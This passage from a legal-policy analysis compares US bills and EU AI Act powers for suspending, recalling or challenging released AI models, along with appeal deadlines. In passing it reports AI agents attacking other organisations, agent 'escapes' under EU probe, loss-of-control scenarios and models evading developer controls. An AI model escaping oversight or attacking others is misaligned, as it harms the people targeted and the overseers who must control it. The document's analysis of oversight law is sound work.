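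The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private firm licensed by the under secretary. This would apply to developers that, over three years, have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would have access to the developer's staff, records and systems. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions keep the catastrophic risk of its models below their expected benefits.

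The bill deals with late discoveries mainly through these verifiers. Suppose a verifier finds a developer's precautions adequate in January, and in April researchers discover a capability nobody had tested for. If the verifier decides that its January finding no longer holds, it must send the developer and the under secretary a new report within seven days. If it concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, so that the secretary can consider an emergency order. The under secretary can also require a new assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident. But an outsider with new evidence has no right to make the verifier or the under secretary review the model again.

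A verifier that depends on a developer for its income may be slow to report problems. The bill counters this by requiring the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. The verifier can keep its licence if it shows that it reported the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

The bill also shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. An injured person could sue only if the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. However, victims could recover nothing from a verifier that had merely been careless.

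The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, this provision targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI rest on SB 53, so similar complaints would need a new basis in federal law. State attorneys general who signed up to receive the federal reports could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. People could still bring ordinary injury claims, because the bill leaves generally applicable state laws in place.

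Trahan has since begun to revise the bill. An outline she published on 19 November would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal rules and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Neither account mentions a change to the hearing procedure for emergency orders.

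### Shutting down a model after an incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to maintain the technical ability to cut off users or shut down their most powerful systems. If a "covered incident" occurred, the secretary of homeland security would have emergency power to order a company to use that ability, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July.

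The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others through a hosted service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would probably not cover a developer that only publishes a model's parameters.

A covered incident must already have happened, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act on a risk. Some of the incidents involve serious harm, such as unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Others require no damage, such as a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could include an agent that books the wrong flight because it misunderstood an instruction. The secretary would have to keep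 the response proportionate to the incident, but the definition is so broad that officials would have to decide which malfunctions warrant a response.

The definition is also too narrow in excluding anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests. The bill probably would not have covered the danger reported to officials in June, because researchers had found a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards but nobody had reported a covered incident.

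A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The bill provides no hearing on the order and does not specify who has to prove what. The company could go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This is an advantage for the company over the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer might have to wait 45 days before going to court.

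The order has no expiry date, and the bill contains no procedure for lifting it. If a developer fixed the problem in the fourth month, the 60 days for going to court would already have passed. The developer could ask the secretary to withdraw the order, but the bill does not require the secretary to answer. A fixed deadline would then hurt the developer, much as it hurts victims who discover an injury late.

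### Reviews by the National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act relies on review before release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before releasing them, and again before releasing a substantially modified version, according to MeriTalk. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by 30 more, to check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

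The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release it anyway. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but a model could reach the public because the NSA had too few staff to finish a review.

Gottheimer argues that the government must examine such models before people can use them, because outside testers lack the security clearances and capacity to do so instead. But a review that ends at release cannot address harm that appears a year later. The NSA would review a model again only if its developer wanted to release a substantially modified version, so a developer whose model was causing harm could avoid another review by leaving it unchanged. MeriTalk mentions no hearing at which anyone could contest the NSA's recommendations.

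Another U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, takes a similar approach through the Department of Energy. It would prohibit companies from releasing an advanced system unless they had complied with the department's evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

### A suspension ordered by a judge

In the autumn Anthropic showed members of Congress its own draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge in Washington to get a model suspended, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico. The draft would bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model.

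The department would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the department.

Anthropic has a stake in this design because a letter from the same department forced it to withdraw two models. Its proposal would still correct a fault in the June procedure by having someone outside the government examine the evidence before a suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

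| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Incident that has already occurred | Planned release or substantial modification | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed disaster |
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | NSA | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
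| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No expiry date | Review of 30 days, plus up to 30 more | Not reported |
| Hearing | For the developer, before the order if time allows and on request afterwards | None, but the developer can ask for reconsideration | None reported | Before the judge |
| Burden of proof | Commerce secretary | Not specified | Not reported | Presumably the Commerce Department |
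| Court | District court in Washington, after a final order | Appeals court in Washington, within 60 days | None reported | District court in Washington, from the start |

### What people harmed by a model could do

Each of these proposals treats an emergency order as a dispute between the government and a developer. A person harmed by the model may supply the evidence that starts the process, but has no right to take part in it.

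Under the FRONTIER Act, only the developer can apply for a hearing or for an order to be lifted. Suppose a model helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers and the secretary responds by restricting one function. The hospital might think the whole model should be withdrawn, but it could not ask the hearing officer for that. The attorney general of Massachusetts had the same difficulty in *Bellotti*, though he could at least argue from a general statutory right to a hearing.

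If the secretary issued no order, the hospital would face the presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* that courts do not review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The bill says the secretary "may" issue an order, so a judge would have little reason to depart from that presumption.

The hospital might have a better case if the secretary lifted an order too early. The order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must explain the decision to lift it in writing and publish that decision, with redactions if necessary, so a judge could check the decision against the conditions. The bill does not expressly let an injured person bring such a case, but it does not limit court review of final orders to developers either. The hospital would have to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and prove that restored access threatened it with a concrete injury.

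Under the AI Kill Switch Act, ten deaths could lead to a shutdown order, but the victims' families would have no part in the proceedings. Only the company could ask for reconsideration or challenge the order in the appeals court. The company would have to tell users about the order where practicable, but a business that depended on the system could not contest the shutdown.

Under Anthropic's draft, as reported, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to suspend a model. Federal judges sometimes let affected people join a case or submit written arguments, so an injured person might be heard if the department had already gone to court. Nothing in the reports indicates that an injured person could start the case.

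An emergency hearing could not finish within 30 days if every customer and victim could call witnesses, which is a reason to keep that stage small. Congress could instead give injured people a right to request an order and receive a reasoned answer, without giving them a full role in the hearing. None of the four proposals is known to do this.

### The dispute over acting before a hearing

Supporters of fast orders point out that an attack using AI can spread within hours, while even an expedited hearing takes weeks. If withdrawing a hosted model proves to be a mistake, the government can restore access, but it cannot reverse deaths caused by leaving the model available. Supporters also argue that control helps the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that more customers will trust developers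 who can shut down their systems.

The Constitution does not always require the government to hold a hearing before it acts. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials stop dangerous mining immediately. The Court relied on the need for swift action, the criteria Congress had set for the orders, and the mine owners' right to a prompt hearing afterwards. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern fairly closely. The June letter did not, because the public had seen no criteria for it and the Act behind it did not guarantee a later hearing.

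Whether the government should suspend a model before a hearing depends on how likely the harm is. Suppose a suspension costs users and the developer $40 million a day. If each day of continued access carries a 1 in 100 chance of an attack costing $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a day, and the government should suspend the model immediately. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 million a day, and the suspension costs four times what it saves. Officials would have to act on their estimate of that chance before the hearing meant to test it.

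Opponents can also object that an order may cut off programmers who use the model to find and repair flaws, as well as attackers who use it to exploit them. Officials seem to have recognised this problem when they exempted operators of critical infrastructure on 26 June, but those operators had by then been without Mythos 5 for two weeks.

A secret order also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reports that some observers suspected the government was targeting the company again. Public evidence doesn't show whether they were right. If the Commerce Department had published its reasons, outsiders could have checked whether it would treat another developer with the same weakness the same way.

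The case for acting first is convincing for a hosted model if the danger is serious and the order expires soon. It does not justify secrecy or a 45-day delay before a judge can look at the evidence. Involving a judge need not slow the government down much. Federal courts can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, normally for no more than 14 days. The judge would at first have only the government's account, but the developer could answer it within two weeks.

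With an open-weight model, the argument for an immediate order is much stronger before publication, while the developer still holds the only copy.

### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

Congress had passed none of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December. Trahan may now go ahead without him because he has not agreed to her changes. She had not published a revised bill by 26 November.

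The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, went to the Homeland Security Committee, and the American AI Security Act went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current term ends. No member of Congress is known to have introduced Anthropic's draft.

Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 normally needed to end debate, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. In September he dismissed calls from the heads of AI companies to slow down, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. In the meantime, the Commerce Department can try to use another export-control letter against a released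 model.

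## Complaints and recall powers in the European Union

A developer can release a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, in the European Union without official approval. But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had express power to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model after its release. Companies that build products on a model can file a formal complaint about its developer, but most people injured by the model cannot. Nobody outside the Commission can require it to order a recall.

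### The duties the Commission enforces

Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, require all developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

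A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but the Act lets the developer decide whether to release the model and does not require it to wait for an answer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, thinks a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

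Developers have until August 2027 to comply with these duties for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model at issue in several of the American lawsuits, in 2024, so a European family probably could not yet accuse the company of breaching the duties with that model.

### From a complaint to a recall

Under Article 89, a company whose AI system incorporates a general-purpose model (a "downstream provider") can complain that the model's developer has broken Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks the company to explain why it qualifies and to give enough information for officials to assess the alleged breach. The Commission promises to examine the information but sets no deadline for doing so.

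A Dutch company that sells hospitals a tool for sorting patients' messages by urgency could complain under Article 89 if it discovered that the developer of the underlying model had never tested the model properly. A hospital that only uses the tool could not complain under that article, and neither could a patient whose message the tool misjudged. The company may not want a recall, because it would lose its own product, and is more likely to ask for better documentation or a repair.

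The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Commission, can also send a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so 31 votes if all the seats are filled. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may then use its powers but does not have to. Outsiders can send evidence to the panel but cannot make it vote on that evidence.

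The Commission can act without a complaint or an alert. Under Article 91, it can require a developer to hand over documents and other information needed to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the source code, so an outsider's complaint can lead to tests that the outsider could not have run.

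The strongest powers are in Article 93 of the AI Act, under which the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall retrieves or disables what customers already have. The developer of a hosted model could do both by switching off access in the EU, but the developer of an open-weight model could only stop distributing it.

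The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. For a recall, it requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The Commission would still have to respect proportionality, the EU principle that an authority must not go further than its aim requires, but this threshold is much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, which requires an imminent catastrophe.

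Before requesting anything, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Article 93 gives complainants no part in these talks, so the Dutch company might learn the terms only after the Commission had closed the case.

Article 94 gives the developer the same procedural rights that EU law gives companies facing product-safety measures. The Commission must state its exact grounds, explain how to challenge the measure and normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Anthropic had no such guarantees when the US government suspended its models in June. Article 94 gives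 no rights to people who consider a measure too weak.

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

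### What an injured person can do

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale. National authorities fill this role for most AI systems, but the AI Office fills it when the same company makes both the system and its underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

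The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. If a mother in Lyon lost her son to a combination of drugs he took on ChatGPT's advice, she could use the tool to allege that the chatbot exploited his age in a way the Act prohibits, because that prohibition applies to AI systems. She could not use it to complain that OpenAI had failed to assess the model's risks before releasing it, although this may be her main grievance.

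Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority* says the authority must take admissible complaints into account in its surveillance work. It does not have to investigate or decide whether the provider broke the law. The AI Office gives complainants a reference number and tells them if a complaint is outside its remit, but does not promise a reasoned decision. This lets officials concentrate on the most serious dangers, but if they do not act on a complaint, the person who made it may never learn why.

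### Who can go to the EU courts

A developer normally has two months to ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul a Commission decision addressed to it. The court reviews whether the decision is lawful and can also change the amount of a fine. The decision applies in the meantime unless the court suspends it. A developer could probably challenge a "request" under Article 93 in the same way, because EU courts judge an act by its legal effects rather than its name, and ignoring the request can lead to a fine.

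Other people face a much harder test, because they usually have to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. In *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a decision concerns people individually only if something sets them apart from everyone else it affects. In *Greenpeace v. Commission* (1998), people living near two power stations in the Canary Islands challenged the EU's funding of the stations. The court dismissed the case because the stations affected them in the same way as any other local resident. Living near a reactor usually gives an American standing before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but it would not be enough in the EU courts. Someone injured by a model with millions of users would probably fail for the same reason, however serious the injury.

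If the Commission does nothing, a person can formally call on it to act and sue if it has not stated its position within two months. But the decision they seek must be addressed to them or concern them directly and individually, and the mother in Lyon would be asking for an order addressed to OpenAI. The Commission could also end the case by replying that it refuses to act. In *Star Fruit v. Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice rejected a company's attempt to make the Commission prosecute a member state, because the Commission had discretion over whether to do so. Article 93 uses the word "may", so the result would probably resemble *Heckler v. Chaney*.

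Downstream providers have a better argument for being allowed to sue. In *Metro v. Commission* (1977), the Court of Justice let a company sue after the Commission had rejected its competition complaint, partly because competition law gave the company a right to complain. Later judgments require the Commission to examine such complaints carefully and give reasons for rejecting them, although it can choose its priorities. Article 89 of the AI Act also gives downstream providers a right to complain. The Commission could reply that competition law has a detailed complaints procedure and the AI Act does not. No EU court is known to have settled this. Even if a company won, it would get a new, better-reasoned decision rather than a recall.

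An approved consumer organisation could bypass the Commission and sue in a national court, because the AI Act is on the list of laws that such organisations can enforce there when a breach harms consumers collectively. But Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and a developer would argue that this bars national courts from hearing cases about those duties. That argument is weaker for rules on AI systems. On 2 December 2026 a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect, and the Commission said that people could enforce it directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

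### The first four months of enforcement

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. In one set, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

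On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was asked about the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations. He said that the Commission could "even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control over models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*), but no qualified alert has become public.

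OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies further questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

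Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, threatening them with fines for late reports will only partly solve the problem. The Commission will also need evidence from the people and companies affected, who lack a formal channel for complaints about a model's developer.

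The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not announced any restriction, recall or fine under its new powers over general-purpose models.

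The case may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exemption prevents the Commission from acting on the summer's incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 gives the Commission some support because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The exemption would also be harder to apply if a company was testing a model it had already released. But even if the Commission wins, the remedy may change how developers run tests without affecting the models on sale.

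The Future Society and other groups have asked EU leaders to make sure that evaluations follow requests for information, with market removal and fines if necessary, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The groups also want the EU to be able to verify what developers tell it.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy had already used data-protection law to restrict two released chatbots. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets national authorities limit or ban a company's use of personal data. On 30 March 2023 the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier a fault had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for training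 on it, produced inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages.

The order took effect at once, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, including clearer information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, which a court in Rome reportedly annulled in March 2026.

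The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On 28 January 2025 it asked what personal data the company collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante does not appear to have announced lifting the order. But DeepSeek had published the parameters of its R1 model ten days before the order, so people in Italy could still run their own copies.

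Both orders came before a full hearing, as the American suspension did, but the Garante made its grounds public. Its conditions for ChatGPT also made clear what OpenAI had to do to resume the service. Privacy law is still poorly suited to reviewing releases, because a model could help someone make a weapon without misusing anyone's data, and the Garante would then have no basis to act.

A single country would also find it harder to repeat the ChatGPT order today. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, which puts the Irish authority in charge of most cross-border cases. Another national authority can still act urgently, but its measures normally last no more than three months.

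### Compared with the United States

The clearest advantage for outsiders in the EU is that the Commission has an express power to deal with a released model. It can inspect the model, demand changes and fine a developer that refuses, without having to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. A business that relies on the model can also complain to the Commission. An American complainant has to fit the danger into consumer law or hope that officials will stretch export controls to cover it.

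Someone injured by a model who complains under Article 85 of the EU AI Act may receive only a reference number, while a person who petitions the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission under section 2.206 gets a reasoned decision. An American with a concrete injury also has a better chance of challenging a public body's decision about a model than a European, who has to pass the *Plaumann* test by showing that the decision affects them differently from everyone else. Privacy complaints are an exception, because anyone whose data a company misuses can complain under the GDPR and go to a national court if the authority does not report on progress within three months.

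The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon give claimants more help in recovering compensation for injuries, but it does not provide for withdrawing the model. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product, a point on which American courts still disagree. It also lets judges order companies to disclose evidence.

A recall therefore depends on the Commission, which has to weigh political consequences as well as safety. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the Commission held back for that reason, an injured European would have little chance of getting a court in Luxembourg to review that decision.

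## Deadlines, and harms that appear after them

People entitled to challenge a decision can still lose by filing too late. In the United States and the EU, they often have about two months from the day of a public authority's decision to challenge it, and that time can run out before the decision has harmed anyone. Injury suits have longer limits, which often start later. Because no US or EU authority approves the release of AI models, only the limits on suits against the developer apply to a release today. If legislators required such approval, the short limits would apply to challenges to it.

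### Two months from the decision

A fixed deadline runs from the date of the decision, whatever people learn afterwards. The Hobbs Act of 1950 sets one for challenges to orders of several federal agencies, including the NRC. Under the U.S. Code's *Review of orders; time; notice; contents of petition; service*, a party aggrieved by a final order has 60 days from its entry, the day the agency formally issues it, to petition a court of appeals. The agency must give notice promptly, but the 60 days still run from entry.

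These 60 days are separate from the 60 days for requesting a hearing on a licence amendment, which start before the NRC has decided on the amendment. Suppose the NRC approves denser fuel racks on 2 March, after a hearing. The group that opposed them has until 1 May to go to court. If an engineer finds in June that the racks are corroding, the group can no longer challenge the approval in court and has to file a section 2.206 petition instead.

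Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows two months to challenge an EU decision, and the courts' rules add 10 days for everyone. The time runs from the day the decision is published or the applicant receives it or, if neither happens, from the day the applicant learns of it. The last rule would help a company that discovers in May that the Commission accepted a developer's safety commitments in January without publishing them, but not a company that knew of the decision in January and discovered in May that the commitments did not work.

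The main argument for short deadlines is that people must be able to rely on a decision. A reactor's owner borrows billions of dollars relying on its licence, and few banks would lend if a court could cancel the licence ten years later over an objection that could have been raised at the start. In a 2020 case about flight paths, the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that deadlines let people proceed "free from the uncertainty that an action may be undone at any time" (text on FindLaw). A short deadline also brings objections together while the officials who made the decision still remember their reasons.

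This argument is weaker for a hosted AI model than for a reactor. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 21 months after releasing it, whereas a reactor's first licence usually lasts 40 years. A developer therefore relies on any one release for much less time. But its customers build products on the model, and they would also suffer if a court could withdraw it at any time.

### Six years from the injury

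Unless Congress has set a different limit, people have six years to sue the federal government from the day their claim "accrues". In *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court decided when a claim challenging an agency's action accrues.

Corner Post is a truck stop in North Dakota that opened in 2018. Like other merchants, it pays a fee whenever a customer uses a debit card. In 2011 the Federal Reserve Board capped the fee at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price, or 23 cents on a $40 purchase. Corner Post joined a suit in 2021, arguing that the cap was higher than Congress allowed. The lower courts dismissed the case because the six-year deadline for challenging the rule had passed in 2017, before the business took its first card payment.

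The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. A person cannot sue under the Administrative Procedure Act before an agency's action has injured them, so the majority held that the six-year limit starts with the injury. It contrasted this limit with the Hobbs Act, which it described as a statute of repose. Such a statute protects the defendant after a set time, even if the claimant has not suffered harm by then.

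The Board had argued that agencies and businesses need to know when a rule is safe from legal challenge. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned of serious damage to the working of government. The majority answered that old rules are never entirely safe, because a company can contest a rule when an agency enforces it, or ask the agency to change it and sue if the agency refuses. The majority added that earlier rulings would make many late suits easy to decide.

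The majority accepted that neither alternative would have helped Corner Post much. The rule binds card networks, so nobody would enforce it against Corner Post, a truck stop, and courts defer to an agency that refuses to change a rule. Someone injured by a licensed AI model would be in a similar position, because the licence would bind only the developer. In August 2025, 14 years after the Board issued the cap, a district judge agreed with Corner Post and set it aside, but he suspended his ruling pending an appeal.

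A drug approval is a closer parallel to a model licence than a fee cap is. Before *Corner Post*, a federal appeals court held that it was too late to challenge the Food and Drug Administration's 2000 approval of the abortion drug mifepristone, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. After *Corner Post*, a challenger with a recent injury could argue that the six-year time limit had only just begun to run. The challenger would still need standing, and the Supreme Court had thrown out the mifepristone case for lack of standing less than three weeks before *Corner Post*.

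If Congress created a licence for AI models but set no deadline for challenging it, the six-year limit would probably apply. A person whom the model first injured in the eighth year could sue until the fourteenth. If Congress instead copied the wording of the Hobbs Act, the same person would miss the deadline by almost eight years. Corner Post knew what it was paying, so the justices did not have to decide whether the six years start before an injured person notices the injury.

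### When the grounds come later

A later-grounds rule keeps the short deadline but gives challengers more time when new grounds arise. Under section 307(b)(1) of the Clean Air Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2015), a challenger has 60 days from the day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes notice of its action. If the challenge rests solely on grounds that arise after the sixtieth day, the challenger has another 60 days from when they arise. Because the challenge must rest "solely" on those grounds, challengers can't use a new objection to revive old ones. Asking the EPA to reconsider does not extend the time.

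An injury that was only a possibility when the agency acted can count as grounds for a later challenge. In *Bethlehem Steel v. EPA*, the EPA had reclassified the area around the company's Indiana steelworks as too polluted, exposing the company to the cost of new controls. The EPA said the company should have challenged an earlier regulation announcing that such reclassifications were possible. The court said the company did not have to contest a regulation merely because it might be harmful some day.

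New information can also support a challenge, but the challenger has to take it to the agency first. In *Oljato Chapter of the Navajo Tribe v. Train* (1975), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., required people with new evidence about pollution controls to ask the EPA to revise its standard, and allowed them to challenge a refusal in court. The agency can then examine the evidence first, and courts can review its answer, unlike a refusal under section 2.206.

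A new court ruling is a less promising ground for a late challenge. On 26 December 2013, North Carolina challenged a 2010 rule on fine particles, arguing that a judgment of 4 January 2013 had given it new grounds. The D.C. Circuit (2015), the same Washington court, dismissed the petition as too late. Even if the 60 days had run from the judgment, they would have ended on 5 March 2013, more than nine months before North Carolina filed.

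For AI, a later-grounds rule would raise a dispute about what counts as new. Suppose researchers discover 14 months after a release that a model can design a dangerous virus. The developer could argue that the grounds arose before the deadline because the model had this ability from the first day. *Oljato* supports treating the discovery as the new ground. A legislature could avoid the argument by specifying that the time runs from when the challenger could reasonably have known of the grounds.

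Aviation law gives judges more discretion. Under section 46110 of title 49 (reproduced by OpenJurist), people have 60 days to challenge an order of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a court can accept a later petition only if there were "reasonable grounds" for the delay. The Eleventh Circuit (2016), the appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, treats this deadline as a rule for processing cases rather than a limit on its power to hear them. This matters mainly when the government fails to object to a late petition, because a court can then still hear it.

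The Washington court accepted a late petition from Phoenix against new flight paths. The FAA had changed the routes in September 2014, and the city sued the following June. In between, the FAA was in almost constant contact with the city. In *Maryland v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Justia, 2020), the court identified this contact as the key difference between the two cases and dismissed Maryland's petition. Maryland had waited 929 days after the last change it opposed, and the state had initiated nearly all of its contact with the FAA.

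Howard County in Maryland lost a similar case over noise from aircraft flying below 3,000 feet. It waited 110 days before demanding voluntary changes, and then gave the FAA six months to start negotiating. In the judgment reproduced in ELR (2020), the court found this delay unreasonable. The noise was audible from the first flights, so the court was considering how the county had used its time after learning of the harm. Under this rule, a hospital that spends eight months asking a developer to repair a model could lose its case, unless the agency had encouraged it to wait.

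EU law also makes some allowance for new facts. In *Inpesca v. Commission* (2001), the EU's General Court held that an institution must re-examine a decision that has become final if the person concerned presents substantial new facts. That person can challenge the new decision in court, but the rule does not help anyone whom the original decision did not concern.

### Discovery rules and their outer limits

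Many US states have a discovery rule, which starts the time limit for an injury suit only when the injured person knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause. California normally allows two years. Suppose a man takes an overdose of a medicine in January 2026 because he followed a model's wrong advice, and a doctor finds the resulting kidney damage in June 2027. If the two years ran from the overdose, he would have to sue by January 2028. Under a discovery rule he would have until June 2029, unless he had ignored earlier signs.

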